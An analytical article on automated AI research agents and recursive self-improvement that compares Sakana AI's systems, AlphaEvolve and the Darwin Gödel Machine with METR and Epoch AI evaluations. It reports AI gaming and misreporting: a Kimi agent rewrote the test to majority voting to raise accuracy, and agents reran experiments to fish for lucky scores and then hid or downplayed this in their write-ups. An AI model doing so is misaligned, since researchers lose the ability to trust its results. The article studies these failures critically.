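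These are much more serious work than a thousand single-digit sums. They tackle current problems, and the team reports their drawbacks openly. Most of it is competent engineering, with trade-offs that a single score doesn't show. Ha's team also says that a higher score on a task often does not mean a better scientific contribution, and calls the reviewer's score a proxy for perceived quality.

### What better orchestration adds

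The Agentic Scientist coordinates several worker agents, which try different ideas at the same time and share what they learn. Ha's team concludes that reliable research depends on this coordination as well as on the model. To test this, they had the system improve a program that uses reinforcement learning to train a small language model to solve mathematics problems. In this method, the model learns from whether its answers are right. They ran each setting three times.

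Two workers reached a score comparable to one worker's best in less than half the time. Four workers brought no further improvement, perhaps because they all tried similar small changes. The older system's results improved steadily with more search nodes, but these runs suggest that more test-time compute doesn't always help.

Sharing knowledge between workers made the search faster and narrowed the gap between the better worker and the worse one. It did not significantly improve the best program found, though with only three runs per setting, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit. On this evidence, the orchestration mostly saves time, and the case that it makes the research more reliable is weaker.

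The team also compared three combinations of model and tool on this task. Kimi K3 in Pi did about as well as Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code, finished faster and cost 75% less. GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex followed its instructions so literally that it never retuned the settings after changing the algorithm, which hurt its results. Following instructions this literally would be harmless, or even welcome, in ordinary programming, but it can make a stronger model do worse at research.

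More seriously, in two of the three Kimi runs the agent changed how the program tested itself. The original test let the trained model answer each question once, while the agent's version took the most common of several answers, which raises accuracy without improving the training. The instructions asked for a better training algorithm and did not forbid changes to the test. The system's evaluator and its list of checks both missed the change, and the team found it only by auditing the code by hand. Kimi still did well after they excluded the affected programs.

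The older system had a similar weakness. Lu and colleagues report that, on the language-model template, its code often leaked information about the text the model was supposed to predict, making the results look deceptively good. A reviewer who saw only the paper would think the result was excellent. If stronger models find more such shortcuts, their papers may score higher for that reason too.

According to Ha's team, experts in a 2026 benchmark called *MLReplicate* reviewed ten agent-written papers that an automated review pipeline had accepted, and 59% of their reviews flagged fabricated or unsupported claims. The team also cites Ziming Luo, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Nihar Shah, who audited two open-source research systems and found hidden flaws such as picking results after seeing the test data. A language model detected these flaws far more reliably from the logs and code than from the paper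 alone.

Lu and colleagues gave the Automated Reviewer only the finished paper to make the comparison with human reviewers fair, and they suggest adding experiment logs later. A similar program with access to the logs and code could test whether newer models make fewer of these errors. METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete already give independent reason to expect newer models to write better code. Neither of Sakana AI's graphs measures whether newer models' conclusions are also more often true.

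## Whether the results make AI systems better

The AI Scientist's papers matter for recursive self-improvement only if someone builds on them, and Sakana AI has not reported anyone building on the system's findings. Several other systems, most of them from the same company, have improved AI, but they searched for ways to raise a score that people had chosen in advance.

### No reported reuse

When Sakana AI opened its RSI Lab, it published a list of its earlier work on self-improvement, with the main achievement of each project. For LLM-Squared this was a training algorithm, for the Darwin Gödel Machine a large rise in a benchmark score, and for ShinkaEvolve a formula that improves one type of language model. For The AI Scientist it was the article in *Nature*. The list doesn't mention any of the system's findings being used in a model, though it was the obvious place to do so.

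Companies could have reused the system's results without disclosing it, since they keep many training methods secret. But reuse would be surprising given what the system has worked on. The accepted workshop paper reported the failure of a method that the system had not properly tested, and the other two submissions were about crop pests and mislabelled data.

Even the ALIFE 2026 paper, which people wrote with The Agentic Scientist, does little to improve AI systems. It covers error diffusion, a way of training neural networks without backpropagation, the standard method. Ha's team reports 61.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, where ordinary networks passed 90% years ago. The paper addresses a good scientific question, whether a learning rule closer to biology can work at all, but the answer won't improve the next language model.

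### Better training losses

In two of Sakana AI's projects, language models wrote new loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise.

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, describe the project that Sakana AI calls LLM-Squared. It concerns a late stage of training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Let π be the probability that the model gives to an answer, and π₀ the probability it gave before this stage. Then

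ρ = log[π(preferred)/π₀(preferred)] − log[π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)]

starts at 0 and grows as the model learns to favour the preferred answer. The usual method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises the average of log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a setting that the developer chooses. The team searched for a better function of βρ.

GPT-4 wrote each candidate as a short piece of Python, after seeing earlier candidates and their scores. The system used the candidate to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters, then scored that model on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions for which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten. After about 100 candidates and some further tests, the team settled on DiscoPOP:

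*f* = (1 − *w*) × log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + *w* × e^(−βρ)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and rises with βρ, so the formula shifts from DPO's loss to an exponential one as the model learns.

DiscoPOP's gain over DPO was small. It scored 7.916 on MT-Bench and DPO scored 7.888, but the official release of the same DPO model scored only 7.810, so the two versions of DPO differed by more than DiscoPOP gained. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which the search had not used, DiscoPOP raised the win rate against GPT-4 from 11.2% to 13.2%, each with a standard error of about one percentage point. After correction for answer length, DiscoPOP and the official DPO model had nearly the same win rate, at 14.8% and 14.7%. On summarising forum posts, DiscoPOP did slightly worse than DPO on three of four measures.

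*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024), a paper by other researchers, suggests combining DiscoPOP with a loss learned in a different way.

GPT-4 stayed the same, and the models it helped to train did not write any of the candidates. Lu and colleagues left that to future work. The trained models would probably have done it badly, because a model with 7 billion parameters was then a much weaker programmer than GPT-4.

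Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) applied *ShinkaEvolve* to a different part of training, in mixture-of-experts models. These models contain many small networks called experts, and a router sends each token (a word or part of one) to a few of them. Without correction, the router tends to overuse some experts and underuse the rest, so developers add a second loss that encourages the router to spread tokens evenly.

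A group of language models proposed changes to this balancing loss. To test each change, the system trained a 556-million-parameter model on about 2 billion tokens. The score was the model's final prediction error plus a measure of how unevenly it used its 64 experts, and lower was better. Because every test required training a model from scratch, the search ran for only 30 rounds.

The winning loss kept the existing formula, which several popular open models use, and added a term for neglected experts. The term acts only when an expert receives less than 0.1% of the tokens, and is up to three times as strong when the router relies on very few experts. Lange's team then trained a model of 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens. The new loss consistently did better than the old one at three strengths of balancing. This result is more convincing than the evidence for DiscoPOP, because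 the improvement held on a larger model and at settings the search had not tried.

Still, the search could only improve the kind of solution it started from. ShinkaEvolve was looking for a better balancing loss, so it was unlikely to discover a way to balance the experts without one. A year earlier, *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) had described a human-designed method that needs no extra loss. In tests on models of 1 and 3 billion parameters, it gave better performance and balance than the usual approach.

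### A better scaffold

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes the system that comes closest to the popular picture of a program that rewrites itself. The system is named after Schmidhuber's theoretical Gödel machine, which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real software, so the Darwin Gödel Machine makes the change and tests it.

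The first agent was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studies the logs of its test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The modified agent attempts tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of problems in existing software. It enters the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a better one.

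After 80 rounds, which took about two weeks, the best agent solved 50.0% of the SWE-bench tasks, up from 20.0%. A separate run on Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%. The changes let the agent view a few lines of a file instead of all of it, replace a single passage of text, and make several attempts and have a model pick the best. The final SWE-bench agent was about as good as the best human-designed open-source agent whose results the benchmark's team had reproduced.

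The team also put other models into the original and final scaffolds:

| Model | SWE-bench score, original scaffold | SWE-bench score, final scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used in the search | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no better than its predecessor with the crude scaffold but clearly better with the improved one. A good scaffold can therefore matter more as models improve, at least up to a point.

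Lange and colleagues found something similar when they used ShinkaEvolve to design a scaffold for contest mathematics. They ran the search with GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, and the scaffold also helped three stronger models.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's most interesting result for recursive self-improvement comes from a control experiment. Zhang and colleagues ran a version in which the original agent wrote every change, so agents that had become better at coding never used that skill to write the next version. Progress levelled off much sooner than in the full system, which is evidence that an improved agent was better at making further improvements.

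The result is also evidence about a narrow skill. The agents edited their own tools and routines, while the foundation model, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed. Zhang's team says agents could in principle rewrite their training scripts and train a new foundation model, but it left this for later because of the cost and complexity.

The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes two newer systems of this kind. The Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by the productivity of a clade, meaning an agent and its descendants. That makes sense because the agent that fixes the most software bugs may not produce the best successors. Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task.

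### Cheaper computing

The best example of AI improving a leading model comes from AlphaEvolve, a system Google DeepMind introduced in *AlphaEvolve* (May 2025). It uses Gemini models to propose changes to a program. It runs each new version, scores it automatically and saves it in a database that it draws on for later attempts.

One search was for a formula that rates how well each machine in a data centre suits a job. Google added the formula to its scheduling software, where it recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's worldwide computing power. Google had used it for more than a year before the announcement.

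In another search, AlphaEvolve looked for better ways to split up a large matrix multiplication that is central to training Gemini. According to *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), AlphaEvolve had no description of the hardware and learned only from how long each version took to run. It made the calculation 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

These two numbers imply that the calculation took only about 5% of the training time, so making it infinitely fast would have saved no more than that. To shorten training by a lot, AlphaEvolve would have to find improvements in many places, or one that helps the model learn more from each step.

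Google DeepMind also reports a simpler arithmetic circuit for a coming generation of its AI chips, and a speed-up of up to 32.5% in FlashAttention, a widely used routine in language models. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports that a year later, AlphaEvolve was a regular tool for chip design, and the payments company Klarna had used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. Klarna's gain was far larger than the one on Gemini, probably because Google's engineers had already removed most of the waste from their own code.

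Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, point out that AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the model it runs on. This creates a feedback loop that includes a frontier model. But cutting training time by 1% only makes the same model cheaper to train. The model becomes more capable only if Google spends the savings on more training or more experiments, and a 1% saving funds very little of either.

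### What The Agentic Scientist found

The most striking number from Ha's team is in a study of Doc-to-LoRA, a method that some of the same researchers had published earlier. Doc-to-LoRA reads a document and produces an adapter, a small set of changes to a language model's weights that lets the model answer questions about the document without having it in the prompt. For a long document, the method makes one adapter for each chunk of text and merges them, and facts from different chunks can then interfere with one another.

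The Agentic Scientist started from the paper and its code. The test was to find a four-digit number in one of up to four facts hidden in a long text. The score was the share of exact answers, averaged over text lengths up to 65,536 tokens. The underlying language model, Gemma-2-2b, stayed fixed, and each attempt had three hours on one GPU.

In the run with Claude Opus 5, redesigning the network and changing the training goals never raised accuracy above 51.7%. Accuracy rose to 90.8% when the system began merging the adapters based on the question. Removing text that was irrelevant to the question and splitting the document at natural boundaries raised it to 98.0%. The system concluded that the adapters had already been good enough and that the model had been using the wrong ones.

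This is better research than the workshop paper. It identifies a cause, and separate tests of each component support the explanation. But the task is artificial, and Ha's team says others still need to test the idea elsewhere. Adapters are appealing partly because a developer can make one once and reuse it for any question. The 98% version loses some of that advantage because the question helps decide which text goes into the adapter. A run with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the same task never reached 50%.

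The system also designed an optimizer, a procedure for finding good settings for another program. It added small neural networks with 364 parameters to CMA-ES, a standard method that tries many random variations and moves towards the best. The networks adjust the method's steps and were trained on synthetic problems. The Agentic Scientist ranked designs by how well they trained a simulated four-legged robot. The best design matched or beat CMA-ES on five of seven other simulated control tasks, but did worse on the other two, a running robot and a hopping one.

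The team has released the optimizer in evosax, an open-source library that Lange created, so other researchers can use it. This is the closest any discovery by the AI Scientist series has come to being reused. But developers mostly train language models with a different kind of optimizer, which calculates which way to change each weight, so the release is unlikely to help build The Agentic Scientist's successor.

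In the reinforcement learning project, which did train a language model, accuracy on unseen mathematics problems rose from 47.8% to as much as 68.0%. The gains came from combining published techniques, which the system could have found on the web or known from its training. This would still be useful to a company, since the improvement doesn't depend on the techniques being new. However, the starting program was simple, and a human expert might have gained about as much by adding the same techniques.

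### Who sets the score

Ha's team distinguishes its Agentic Scientist from AlphaEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, which search for programs "under a pre-specified objective". The Agentic Scientist can draft its own task and tests from a short description, but all three of its discoveries above came from searches with a fixed score. The team warns that on larger tasks the drafting step may fail to produce a working program and tests. People prepared the five tasks in the team's main comparison by hand.

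The original AI Scientist chooses its own question and has no such score. That is closer to what a scientist does, and it helps explain why the system has done so little to improve AI. An engineer can time a program that AlphaEvolve has made faster and then use it, but when The AI Scientist writes a paper, someone has to read it, check the code and work out whether the result matters.

A good scoring function takes work to write, however. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) notes that the user typically supplies AlphaEvolve's scoring function. The experts studied in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months discovering which constraints and rewards led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. Google DeepMind, by contrast, said it could set up most of its mathematics problems within hours. Both accounts are believable, because it is easy to write a test for how many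 spheres fit around another sphere, and much harder to write one when the expert's requirements become clear only after a program violates them.

Companies can improve AI systems a lot by optimizing fixed scores, because training time, running costs and prediction error are easy to measure. Someone still has to decide which score to improve next and notice when the answer is outside what the search covers, as with the method that needed no balancing loss. The AI Scientist attempts this part of research, but it doesn't yet do it well enough to replace the people who do it for AlphaEvolve.

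### Why a higher score may not carry over

Sakana AI has seen benchmark gains vanish in real use and loops drift from the conditions they started with, which is a reason to be cautious about these results too.

Luck is one reason a gain can vanish. Suppose 100 new loss functions are all as good as DPO, and random differences between training runs shift each MT-Bench score with a standard deviation of 0.04 points. The best of the 100 would then beat DPO by about 0.10 points on average, slightly more than the 0.09 by which the top candidate in LLM-Squared beat it. The true size of the random variation is unknown, but 0.04 is plausible because it is about half the difference between the two versions of DPO.

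That candidate was a loss called DBAQL, not DiscoPOP, and its lead disappeared on AlpacaEval, where it won 10.7% of comparisons and DPO won 11.2%. All seven discovered losses the team singled out had beaten DPO on MT-Bench, but only three did so on AlpacaEval. DiscoPOP ranked only sixth of the seven on MT-Bench. The team chose it because it did well on several tests, which is the right way to choose but required tests outside the search.

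A result may also depend on conditions that never changed during the search. LLM-Squared tried every loss with β at 0.05. When the team later raised β to 2.5 or more, training with DiscoPOP collapsed. At 0.01, the model got stuck writing mostly negative film reviews when it was supposed to write positive ones. In The Agentic Scientist's mathematics project, one of the best training programs used such aggressive settings that training sometimes broke down when the team ran it again.

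Even when a high score isn't due to luck or unusual settings, it may measure something slightly different from what people want. The search for an optimizer scored each design by its average performance over the whole run. Two of the four designs beat CMA-ES on that measure, but the robots they trained still performed poorly at the end.

Google researchers had the same general problem when they used AlphaEvolve to design probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes a typical project as a small run, then work to find out why results on held-out data lagged behind the score, then a larger run.

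The Darwin Gödel Machine's gains transferred better than most, but they also shrank on benchmarks it had not evolved on. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20.0% for the original. If that test used 200 tasks, the difference could easily be due to chance.

People can catch these problems in a single search by testing the winner on something new. This is harder in a loop, because if the system uses the new test to decide which version to keep, the test becomes part of the score and the next round needs another. A loop with many rounds therefore needs a steady supply of new tests, or feedback from real use.

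### How far along the loop each system gets

| System | AI gets a result without people | The result is correct and new | It improves an AI system | The improved system does research better | Later rounds yield as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist | During a run | Not in the accepted paper | No reported case | No | No |
| LLM-Squared | During the search | A new loss with a small gain | Slightly, on some tests | Not tested | Not tested |
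| ShinkaEvolve (balancing loss) | During the search | Yes, and it held on a larger model | Yes, in experiments | Not tested | Not tested |
| The Agentic Scientist | During the search | Partly; some gains came from known methods | Yes, on small models | Not tested | Not tested |
| AlphaEvolve | During the search | Yes, and Google uses the results | Yes, Gemini's training takes 1% less time | Not shown | Not shown |
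| Darwin Gödel Machine | During the search | Yes, judged by benchmarks | Yes, its own scaffold | Yes, at editing that scaffold | Unknown |

The Darwin Gödel Machine goes furthest toward improving AI systems, since its improved agents made the next round of changes. But every round used the same model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team tested the final agent with Claude 3.7 Sonnet only to measure its score, and did not continue the search with that model. Anthropic had built the newer model without the Darwin Gödel Machine's help.

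None of these projects has reported improving a foundation model and then using the improved model for a second round of research. Google may have come close to this, if it trained later Gemini models with the faster calculation and then used them to run AlphaEvolve. But in its 2026 update, Google DeepMind gives no comparison that would show whether this made AlphaEvolve better at research.

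## How much AI research agents can do without people

The AI Scientist ran on models from 2024 and early 2025, so its failures are poor evidence of what agents can do now. In 2026 researchers gave much stronger models whole research projects. The agents did nearly all the engineering without help, but their results fell well short of those in a good human paper.

### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI's InnovationEval tests whether agents can invent a technique that improves language models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Epoch AI takes a successful method that people published recently and asks models that have never seen it to find something as good. For this round it chose Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a post-training method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Post-training turns a model that only predicts text into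 one that is good at tasks.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each got 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. They had to beat a strong existing method, which meant coming up with ideas, implementing them, analysing the results and deciding when to give up. If the existing method scores *b*, SDPO scores *s* and the agent's method scores *a*, the agent has achieved this share of the human method's gain:

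(*a* − *b*) / (*s* − *b*)

Sol achieved 35% on a generous reading, but its method made training much slower. The figure fell to 15% when the team compared scores at similar training times and counted only the part of the method that the task allowed. Even that 15% seems to have come from older methods that Sol already knew. Claude Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

The agents' own write-ups made their results look much better than they were. When progress stalled, both agents repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would eventually produce a good score. The transcripts show that both models knew this would inflate their scores but did it anyway. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both write-ups also explained the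 agents' mechanisms at length without making clear that these did little or came from earlier work. Owen and Bye point out that a person would have to check everything such an agent reports, which makes the agent much less useful for research.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, came out before Epoch AI finished. Their training data probably included the SDPO paper, in which case they only had to make a known idea work. Astra got the highest score with a partial copy of SDPO. It did not credit SDPO, although it had searched the starting code for that name. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and abandoned it after several bad results. Epoch AI also gave the older Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it still didn't match the original result, so a shortage of ideas is only part of what limits these agents.

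This standard is harsh because people already knew that SDPO worked, and nobody counts the human projects that tried to improve post-training and found nothing. A good researcher with the same 3,000 GPU-hours might well have failed too. The result also comes from a single task, and Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better on it than models from a year earlier would have.

### Two unpublished papers

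Epoch AI's agents knew which number to raise. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents without giving them such a target. They gave the agents the central questions of two papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet made public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the same questions, were asked to grade the results as they would a conference submission. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation.

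One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how well developers can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike what it has seen before. For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 worth of model use, and access to GPUs and the open web.

The agents handled the engineering very well. They surveyed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and robustness checks, and produced complete papers. When four rented machines kept crashing, one agent traced the fault to a missing system directory and fixed it. The only technical obstacle the agents could not overcome was a bug in the scaffold, which the team patched. Nine of 11 collaborators had predicted that the agents would get stuck in a loop of errors.

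The authors rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the persona paper got a 2 and the table paper a 1.

The agents' main weakness was judgement. They started with sensible hypotheses, close to the ones the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after experiments too small to show whether they were right. On the persona project, the agent set aside 42 hours for exploration and committed to an approach after five. Each agent tried its most ambitious idea first, so giving up quickly left it with its least ambitious one. Viet Nguyen, who graded the table paper, objected that the agent had tested a few signals from inside the model and, when those failed, concluded that no internal signal could work.

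Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, even after the team had extended the deadline by a day.

The agents also made little use of good advice. Each agent could send its draft to a separate AI reviewer that saw only the PDF. Over some fifteen rounds of revision, that reviewer never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the same objections as the human experts did later. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, but they kept the same experiments. A human student who had received the same rejection ten times would probably have started again. The agents also gave too much weight to the most lenient of the outside reviewing programs.

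Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that their agents hid or misrepresented results, but Epoch AI's agents did. This may be because Epoch AI's agents were trying to raise a score, while those in the Kirgis study could report a failed experiment as a negative result in a paper.

Getting an experiment to run is easier than getting a new method to work. When a method fails, someone again has to judge whether the idea is wrong, the code has a bug or the settings need more tuning. This difference may explain why the two studies also seem to disagree about engineering, with Owen and Bye considering carrying out ideas a bottleneck.

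Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. The team therefore repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and saw nearly all the same failures. Some of the faults also don't depend on the graders' taste. Both papers exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them unread, and the persona paper had no figures in its main text, while the human authors included 15 in theirs.

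Claude Opus 4.8's papers did worse than The AI Scientist's workshop paper, even though Claude Opus 4.8 is a far stronger model than those used for the workshop paper. This is probably because the reviewers of Claude's papers applied a higher standard and knew the subject much better.

### Faster progress on tasks with clear answers

METR's measurements give a very different impression. METR estimates each model's time horizon. A model with a time horizon of ten hours completes half of the tasks that would take a skilled person ten hours. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

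The horizon on METR's largely software tasks now doubles about every 3.6 months, which amounts to tenfold growth a year. The doubling time used in the *Nature* article was seven months, METR's original estimate for 2019 to 2025 (METR, 2026), which amounts to growth of about 3.3 times a year. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so at the older rate it would have reached about seven hours by November 2026.

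The exact horizons are uncertain, partly because few people have the time to attempt very long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated how errors in these times would affect the horizons and their doubling time. A systematic error as large as the differences between the people tested would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from 12 to 62. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but it could still be wrong if more skilled people attempted METR's harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler had no data to test.

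Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another complication in data on 228 tasks and 26 models. Tasks that take people two minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes, so models crossed that range easily. Going from 30 minutes to five hours is a much bigger step than going from three minutes to 30, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the earlier growth less impressive, but it doesn't explain away the recent growth, because current models are well past 30 minutes, where difficulty for AI rises much more regularly with human time.

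METR also included tasks that call for judgement, and models did worse on those. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises MIT Technology Review, reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But Kinniment and colleagues report progress on tasks that are hard to score, so the gap may narrow.

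### Why a cheap and reliable check matters

Agents do best on tasks where a program can check the answer, for two reasons. Developers can train models on such tasks by reinforcement learning, because the program can reward right answers automatically. An agent can also use the check while it works, by trying many solutions and keeping the ones that pass.

The clearest examples are in mathematics. In November 2026, Claude and the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities (2026) certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere* (2026), an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture in December, with its main result also in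 Lean.

The failures in AI research don't show that models can't have original ideas. But a checkable answer isn't enough for agents to succeed, since they failed at Epoch AI's task even though it had a fixed score. The kind of check also matters. A proof checker accepts or rejects a proof, and the result doesn't vary by chance. Scoring a training method requires training a model, which takes many GPU-hours, and the score varies from run to run. The agent can therefore try far fewer ideas, and it can mistake a lucky run for progress.

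A program that judged research reliably could check research done by AI, and Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could also use one to train better agents. Their AI reviewers repeatedly rejected two bad papers, which is promising, but they weren't tested on good papers and might have rejected those too. The Automated Reviewer in The AI Scientist was too lenient and accepted about half of the papers that ICLR 2025 had rejected.

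Nobody knows how much of the work at a frontier company needs this kind of judgement, as Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge. If most progress comes from improving scores on metrics that people have already defined, agents could take over much of the work while remaining poor at open-ended research.

### How The Agentic Scientist works

Sakana AI's newer system is an attempt to make open-ended research more like a task with a score. Ha's team thinks that fully autonomous agents have a limited "ideation radius" (their ideas stay close to where they started) and that they search short-sightedly, by hill-climbing. A hill-climbing agent makes a small change, keeps it if the score goes up, and repeats. This works well for finding small improvements. But a new method often does worse than a well-tuned old one until someone tunes it too, so the agent discards it.

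The Agentic Scientist starts from a task specification, which a person or a drafting agent can write. The specification contains a starting program, a program that scores candidates during the search and, optionally, another that tests the winning candidate at the end. A contract sets the form a candidate must take and how the system will evaluate it. When an agent drafts the specification, a separate check ensures that the search and the final test use different data. A similar check on training and test data would have helped the paper accepted at ICLR's workshop.

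Several workers then explore different hypotheses in parallel, each in its own workspace. In every cycle, an ideation agent reads what the workers have tried so far but is not allowed to run anything. It writes a falsifiable hypothesis, a plan and a rubric, which is a list of conditions that the experiment must meet. An execution agent then writes the code and tests it. Recording the hypothesis before the results come in makes it harder for the system to invent one afterwards that fits them.

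At the end of a cycle, each worker passes its conclusions to the others. The system can also regularly clear the accumulated notes, keeping only the best program, so that old results don't influence every new idea. These are sensible remedies for a narrow search, but more workers don't guarantee more variety. In the team's test, four workers did no better than two.

A worker adopts a candidate as its new best program whenever the candidate runs correctly and scores higher, even if it fails part of its rubric. This is a weakness of the rubrics, because later cycles can build on a program that raised the score without properly testing the idea behind it.

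After the search, agents compare the winning program with baselines and remove its new parts one at a time to see which matter. The writing agent has to link the claims in its paper to the results behind them. An audit agent then checks each draft for numbers that don't match the data and for overstated conclusions, and sends the paper back if it finds any. The original AI Scientist had no comparable step. An audit like this might have caught the wrong settings and captions in the workshop paper, but it is less likely to catch a badly designed experiment whose results the paper reports correctly.

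### Who did what in the ALIFE paper

For the paper accepted at ALIFE 2026, people chose the research question and the benchmarks and wrote the first rubrics. The question was whether error diffusion, which avoids backpropagation, could do more than sort things into two classes. One rule forbade the system from covertly reintroducing backpropagation, for example through software that calculates gradients automatically. Breaking that rule could have raised the system's score.

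Within these limits, a development version of The Agentic Scientist did most of the technical work. It came up with "modulo error routing", a rule for which output errors reach which units inside the network, which allowed the network to learn more than two classes. It also found three changes that made training more stable. In its tests, their importance depended on the task. Wider sigmoids (the curves that turn a unit's input into its output) were critical for handwritten digits, while centring the error signals mattered much more for photographs.

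People then decided to try the method on reinforcement learning. They started from the best existing version, prepared the simulated robots and a video game, and required the system to keep the objective of PPO, a standard algorithm in the field. The system adapted error diffusion to PPO and tested several variants. The results were comparable to those of standard methods on several robot tasks but less consistent on a humanoid robot and the game.

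Before submitting the paper, the researchers checked the code against the hypotheses, the tables against the code, and every reference against the claim it was cited for. They removed several citations that didn't support the text and added missing ones, including the original work on error diffusion, which survives only on an archived web page. The draft had said the new method "significantly exceeds" the version trained with backpropagation. The researchers added statistical analyses and changed this to say that the two perform on par.

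Ha's team counted how much of the text changed:

| Revision | Words inserted | Words deleted |
|---|---|---|
| From the system's draft to the submitted paper | 664 (17.5%) | 405 (10.7%) |
| From the submitted paper to the final version | 1,329 (32.8%) | 630 (15.6%) |

Each percentage is relative to the paper's length before that revision. The larger revision came after acceptance and mostly responded to the reviewers' requests for clearer explanations. The reviewers had recommended a strong accept, a weak accept and a weak reject.

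Word counts are a poor guide to how much people contributed. Most of the draft survived until submission, which is impressive, but changing "significantly exceeds" to "on par" takes only a few words and withdraws one of the paper's main claims. The audit agent is meant to catch this kind of overstatement, but this was a development version, so it is unclear whether the finished system would have caught it. People also made the decisions that Opus 4.8 handled badly in the shadow evaluations: what to study, what would count as a fair test and when to move on.

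### Research work inside the frontier companies

The largest AI companies have better models than outsiders can test, and far more reason to use them. They have handed coding over to AI more completely than any other part of research. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued in Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI had already automated a major component of AI R&D by writing code, and that researchers increasingly use it to write tests and check code too.

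Public examples of models doing more than this are rarer. In July 2026, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to post-train a smaller model, Luna, and saved its researchers several weeks. Kirgis and colleagues note that this is missing from the 81-page document OpenAI published about its models' capabilities and safety. Helping with post-training is much less than running it, and OpenAI's announcement does not make clear how many of the decisions Sol made.

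The best outside evidence comes from METR's study of Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. METR's estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled rests mainly on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on that index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's older models were better than their scores indicated, which would make the later improvement look too steep.

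Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the speed-up. Lorica also points out that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of whether Anthropic's models are getting better at open-ended research at the same rate, or whether they do any of it alone.

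Outsiders can't check most of this. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep confidential information from other developers. That is a legitimate reason, but readers must therefore rely on METR's judgement. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

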